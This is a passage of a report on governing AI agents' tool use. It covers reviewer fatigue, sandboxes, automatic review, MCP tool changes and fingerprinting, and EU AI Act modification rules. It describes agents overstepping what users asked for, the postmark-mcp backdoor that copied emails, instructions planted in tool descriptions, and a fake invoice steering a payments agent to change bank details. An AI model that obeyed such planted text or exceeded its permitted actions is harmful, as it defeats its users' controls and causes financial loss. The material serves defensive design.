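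An illustrative d of 0.7 also fits the experiment, but real reviewers probably catch far fewer errors, because bad requests are rare and people stop expecting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to those conditions. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

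These figures change which calls are worth reviewing, even with p and c as before:

| Share of errors caught (d) | Smallest loss worth a review |
|---|---:|
| 70% (illustrative) | £1,430 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | £7,350 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | £20,000 |

At 5%, reviewing the £20,000 payment would only just cover its cost. Approval is therefore worth least where a company uses it most.

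Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was explaining why it had made automatic review the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and finance staff might check a payment more carefully than programmers check a command. The company could measure d for its own finance staff by the same method, occasionally showing them a fake bad payment that can't run.

### How closely people read requests

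Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents at work, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), and they were still more likely to after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.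 The survey wasn't a representative sample and relied on people's own accounts, so it can't establish cause. Still, it gives little support to the idea that warning staff about the risks will make them better reviewers.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers approve by reflex. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and suggests that many do so by reflex, but if one call in 500 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Changes in a reviewer's approval rate over time are better evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

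### Isolation, automatic review and selective approval

Some developers see approval prompts mainly as friction and would rather isolate the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

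A sandbox limits what an agent can do whether or not anyone is watching. One without network access would have stopped PocketOS's agent from sending its delete command. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The accounts-payable agent has to reach the bank to be useful, and a sandbox that allows this will let bad payments through along with good ones.

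Automatic review can cover more of these cases. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those, so people who were already handling a stream of prompts added very little. If an automatic check costs a penny and catches 89% of errors, the approval rule would justify it for any call that could lose more than about £6. (The penny is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out wrongly blocked calls.)

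Automatic review does worse when an agent goes too far while trying to help. In an earlier test on 52 such actions from real sessions, auto mode missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Hossain and colleagues tested software that traced where each file's contents came from and blocked anything that appeared to break the user's instructions. Across two agents, it cut malicious runs that did harm from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed legitimate runs fell from 214 to 206. When the software had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain case, only 77% of legitimate runs finished. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person instead, with an explanation of what is missing.

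This is the best argument for selective approval, in which people review only the calls that fixed rules can't settle and isolation can't contain. Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough alone. In Yan's experiment, a third group saw only ten actions a model had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the group that decided on all 18. Even the testers who saw Anthropic's dangerous command early in a session mostly approved it. Reviewers also need to see the user's request, the call's exact arguments and where those arguments came from.

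The accounts-payable company could combine the responses as follows. All the limits are illustrative.

| Tool | Decided in advance | Decided for each call |
|---|---|---|
| list_invoices | Allow | Log |
| get_bank_details | Allow up to 20 lookups a session | Log, or ask if the agent has read an outside web page |
| initiate_payment | Hide unless an employee has asked for a payment; refuse accounts not in the supplier records | Ask for payments above £1,500 and first payments to a supplier |
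| send_email | Refuse recipients outside the company's contacts | Automatic review; ask if the text contains bank details |
| browse_web | Run in a sandbox with no saved logins and a list of permitted sites | Automatic review of any form the agent submits |

The prompt for a payment should show the account number next to the one in the supplier records, so the employee can compare them without opening another system.

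## Keeping ratings correct as tools change

The accounts-payable company's staff rated one version of each tool, and its access rules apply those ratings. If a tool changes later, the rules will keep applying the old rating until someone notices.

### How a correct rating becomes wrong

The easiest change to detect is one in the tool's definition. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a user's computer, had a tool called execute_command that accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. A company's rules about which commands were safe in one shell might not hold in another. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have found no problem.

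A tool's code can also change while its definition stays the same. In September 2025, someone published postmark-mcp, a software package that let agents send email and impersonated the email service Postmark. Postmark says the publisher used the first 15 versions to win users' trust. Version 1.0.16 then began secretly sending copies of users' emails to an outside server. The change took one line of code, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), and didn't require a new name, description or schema. By ThaiCERT's dates, the malicious version appeared two days after the first upload, so a long list of versions is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

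*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, calls a malicious change to a tool after approval a "rug pull". Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the publisher of postmark-mcp later deleted the package, but that this did not remove it from the computers of people who had installed it.

Ordinary differences between versions can matter just as much. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two versions of DBHub, a database server. Even in read-only mode, the older version ran a call that changed data, while the newer one refused the same call. A company that went back to the older version to undo a faulty update would lose this protection, and the tool's definition would not show the change.

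A tool's rating can become wrong even if its developer changes nothing. An administrator might grant write access to a database login that was read-only. Another team might connect get_bank_details to a chatbot for suppliers, where the same lookup could show one supplier's account number to another.

### New tools on the Banked payments server

Servers also add tools. The payments company Banked has an MCP server with three tools: payments.create, which requests a payment from a customer, payments.search, which looks up payments, and payments.refund. All three are on by default. Banked's *MCP Tools Reference* warns that more tools are coming and may be on by default too. A business that had rated the first three could then have an agent with a fourth, unrated tool.

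Banked advises customers to prevent this by adding a header, a setting that goes to the server with the application's requests. The header lists the tools that the agent may use:

```
X-Allowed-Tools: payments.create,payments.search
```

With this header, the agent cannot issue refunds, and any new tool stays unavailable until the customer adds its name. If the header is missing, the agent gets whatever tools are on the default list at the time.

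The header contains only names, so it would not block a changed version of payments.create. It also works only on Banked's server. A company that uses several servers could keep a similar list in its own software and apply it to all of them.

### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

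Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 server packages and found 907 new tools and 1,197 changes to existing tools' input schemas. Popular third-party servers changed the schemas of about five tools per update on average, while the official reference servers changed about one tool in every four updates. After 580 of the schema changes, every old call still worked, but 412 of these changes also let the agent pass something new. At least 76 of them added or widened an argument that could affect what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran.

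These figures count releases, not days since installation. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of server descriptions did. The registry does not record tool definitions, as *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) points out, so a company has to get them from the server itself. Kraishan also found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't alert applications already using a server when it moves.

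A tool's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools over eleven weeks without changing the version, and the responses of seven tools changed. Such changes don't always affect risk, but checking the version number alone would miss them.

Applications do little to warn users when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including developer toolkits and coding assistants, and could determine how six of them handled a tool whose schema had widened. None of the six asked the user to approve the tool again.

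### An upkeep procedure

MCP has no built-in way for an application to verify that a tool is still the one the user approved, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. A company can do most of this checking itself in five steps:

1. Keep a register with an entry for each tool. The entry gives the tool's owner, version, rating, reasons for the rating, credential, permitted uses and next review date.
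2. Store a fingerprint of each definition. A hash function turns the name, description, schema and annotations into a short code, and changing even one character produces a different code.
3. Block unrated and changed tools. Whenever a server sends its list of tools, the software recalculates the fingerprints and hides any tool that has no entry or doesn't match.
4. Rate a tool again after certain events, such as a new version or a new use.
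5. Compare the ratings regularly with logs, refusals, overrides and incidents.

The software has to put each definition in the same format before calculating its fingerprint. Bharti rechecked 781 stored fingerprints and got 34 false alarms, because the original software had removed extra spaces and the new check had not.

A tool can also change while a call is waiting for approval. Kim and Kang had a model propose calls that left out the recipient, so the tool would use its default. They then changed the default before the calls ran. All 12 delayed calls used the new default, which nobody had approved. The software should therefore check the fingerprint again just before the call runs, and ask for a new approval if it has changed.

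Fingerprints reveal only some of the events in step 4:

| Event | Does the fingerprint check catch it? | Another way to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The definition changes | Yes | Not needed |
| The server adds a tool | Yes: the tool has no entry | Not needed |
| Only the code changes | No | Check the version and the package's own hash, or repeat test calls |
| The server moves to a new host | No | Compare its address with the register |
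| A credential gains powers | No | List its permissions regularly |
| The tool gets a new use | No | Require the owner's consent for each new use |

Test calls can also miss changes in a tool. The method in *ProbeID* records a trusted tool's responses to a set of inputs and later checks whether they are still the same. It would not have caught the postmark-mcp backdoor if the tool's responses stayed the same while it copied the emails. Keeping the package at a reviewed version would have protected existing users, but not anyone who first installed it after the backdoor was added.

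Step 5 can expose mistakes that fingerprints can't. If supplier records change after calls to a tool rated read-only, the rating is probably wrong. If employees keep overriding a block on emails to the company's auditor, the company should add the auditor to its contacts instead of lowering the rating of send_email. After an incident, the company should review every tool involved.

A lack of incidents is weaker evidence, because even 300 payments in a row without an error are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%.

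### When get_bank_details gains the power to edit

Suppose the developer of get_bank_details releases an update that adds an optional argument, new_account_number. If the agent supplies a value, the tool overwrites the supplier's account number in the company's records. The table shows the register entry before the update and after the company has dealt with it. All the details are illustrative.

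| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of accounts payable |
| Version | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Fingerprint | 7c1e… | b94f… |
| Credential | Database login that can read and write | Database login that can only read |
| Confidentiality | High: returns account numbers | High: returns account numbers |
| Financial loss | Low: the tool changes nothing | Low, but only while the login is read-only and the software refuses new_account_number |
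| Permitted use | Paying invoices | Paying invoices |
| Next review | 1 September | 1 December |

The tool's name still begins with "get", and its developer has left the read-only hint in place. The hint and a rule based on names would therefore both wrongly classify the tool as read-only.

Without a fingerprint check, the update would also defeat the company's main protection against fake invoices. A fraudster could send an invoice with instructions to update Harrow Packaging's account number. The agent would change it with get_bank_details and then call initiate_payment, whose definition would be the same as before. The payment would pass the rule against paying unrecorded accounts because the fraudster's account would now be in the supplier records.

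Under the procedure, the software finds that the fingerprint doesn't match and hides get_bank_details. Payments stop because the agent can no longer look up account numbers. An engineer compares the two definitions, tries the new argument on a copy of the database and finds that the agent's login can write to it. The head of accounts payable immediately raises the rating for financial loss to high.

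The agent doesn't need to edit bank details, so the engineer makes the login read-only and sets the software to refuse any call with the new argument. The engineer and the head of accounts payable then agree to return the rating to low and record the conditions. They also check every other tool whose rating depends on the supplier records, starting with initiate_payment. Finally, they store the new fingerprint and make the tool available again.

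If the agent did need to edit bank details, a separate tool for edits would be better, because the company could require approval for edits without delaying lookups. The read-only login is useful in either case, because it would have prevented the edits even if the developer had changed only the code and the fingerprint had stayed the same.

### AWS's maturity levels and the *Recursive Governance* cycle

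AWS's *Tool integration and management practices*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, describes five levels of maturity:

| Level | Register of tools | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | None | Each tool has its own login and logging arrangements |
| 2. Emerging | Lists tools with their owners and versions | Enforcement may be informal |
| 3. Defined | Agents find tools through it | Central permissions and audit logs |
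| 4. Proactive | The single authoritative source for definitions, versions and owners | Teams must register a tool before using it in production |
| 5. Optimized | Rules written as code govern it | New tools must pass several checks before any agent can call them |

Blocking unregistered tools would meet one of the requirements for level 4. But AWS does not mention risk ratings at any level, so a company could keep a complete register of owners and versions without recording which tools can move money. AWS also gives no data on whether organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents.

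*Recursive Governance* proposes a continuous cycle for financial institutions that keeps an inventory of whole agents instead of individual tools. It has been only partly tested, in a simulation with 17 invented agents:

| Phase | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Software scans each agent's configuration for its model, tools, instructions and dependencies on other agents | Proposed only |
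| Registration | The agent gets an identifier and a risk tier | Tiers calculated for the invented agents |
| Validation | The agent has to pass tests suited to its tier before it can run outside development | Proposed only: the simulation assigned the results |
| Monitoring | Software looks for changes in the agent's reasoning, failures in agents it depends on, and new model versions | The first two simulated |

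In the simulation, one agent failed, and the software blocked the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly. The blocking rule requires this, so the result confirms only that the software applied the rule correctly. The monitor also flagged all seven agents whose simulated reasoning had changed and none of the other ten. However, the changes were large, and the simulated reasoning was just randomly generated numbers.

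The cycle's discovery phase records a fingerprint of the agent's instructions but not of its tools' definitions, and a change to a tool does not automatically alter the agent's status. The update to get_bank_details could therefore go unnoticed unless it also affected the agent's reasoning. An institution that adopted the cycle could fix this by also fingerprinting tool definitions during discovery.

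### When a change reopens the application's rating

Changes to tools can also make the application's rating wrong. The EU AI Act addresses this through the concept of substantial modification, which *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the assessment did not anticipate it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

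If the provider of the recruitment agent added a tool that reads staff performance reviews, so that the agent could also rank employees for promotion, this would probably be a substantial modification. CERRE reaches that conclusion about a similar system that a retailer extends from job applicants to existing staff, with new data and video analysis. Other changes, such as replacing the underlying model or adjusting the ranking weights, are harder to classify. They could affect who gets shortlisted, but whether they are substantial modifications depends partly on whether the original assessment covered such changes. Providers therefore have a reason to list in advance the tool changes they expect.

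The accounts-payable agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so it has no conformity assessment to compare a change with. Letting get_bank_details edit records would not change the agent's legal class, even though the company could lose £480,000 as a result. Adding a tool that assesses sole traders' creditworthiness might change it, because sole traders are people and assessing people's credit is a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

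The law is less clear when an agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. CERRE says Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

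A company can apply the same idea to its internal ratings by writing down the assumptions behind the application's rating and reviewing the rating when one of them stops being true. For the accounts-payable agent, the assumptions might be that it cannot edit supplier records, that employees approve payments above £1,500 and that it makes no assessments of people. The update to get_bank_details would make the first assumption false, so the company would review the whole agent as well as the tool.

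### Reducing the cost of upkeep

Computers can compare fingerprints cheaply, but people have to review the changes. Ameur and colleagues counted how many reviews of existing tools four different rules would have required for the releases they studied:

| When the software asks for a review | Reviews | Compatible changes that gave the agent new options without a review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
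| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| Some old calls might no longer work | 617 | 412 |
| The schema might allow something new | 645 | 0 |

The third rule would have missed the update to get_bank_details, because the new argument is optional and every old call still works. The fourth would have caught it with about a third as many reviews as the first. All four rules also require a review of each of the 907 new tools. If each review took ten minutes, the total would be about 485 hours under the first rule and 259 under the fourth.

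The fourth rule ignores descriptions, so it would miss instructions an attacker planted there. A company could have a language model screen changes to descriptions and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Ameur and colleagues also warn that even 645 questions could lead people to approve changes without reading them.

Reviewing similar tools as a group saves more time. In one update, a server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools, so a single review could have covered them all. Tools should share a rating only if they have similar effects, handle similar data and use the same credential. Each tool still needs its own fingerprint so that the company can remove it from the group if it changes.

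A new tool could inherit the highest rating on its server until someone reviews it. For a payments server like Banked's, this would mean treating every new tool as able to move money. The company could then let employees use the tool with approval, instead of blocking it until someone has time to review it.

Reviewing only the tools that changed most often in the past can miss most of those that change next. In Bharti's data, the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes to registry entries. But reviewing the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new ones. Bharti recommends reviewing a description whenever its fingerprint changes and periodically checking the whole registry.

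Installing updates once a quarter would also reduce the number of reviews, because one review could cover several releases. Security fixes shouldn't wait that long, though, because a company that stayed on the older version of DBHub would have kept a read-only mode that could change data. The company should also use its logs to find tools that the agent never calls and remove them, so that it no longer has to maintain them.
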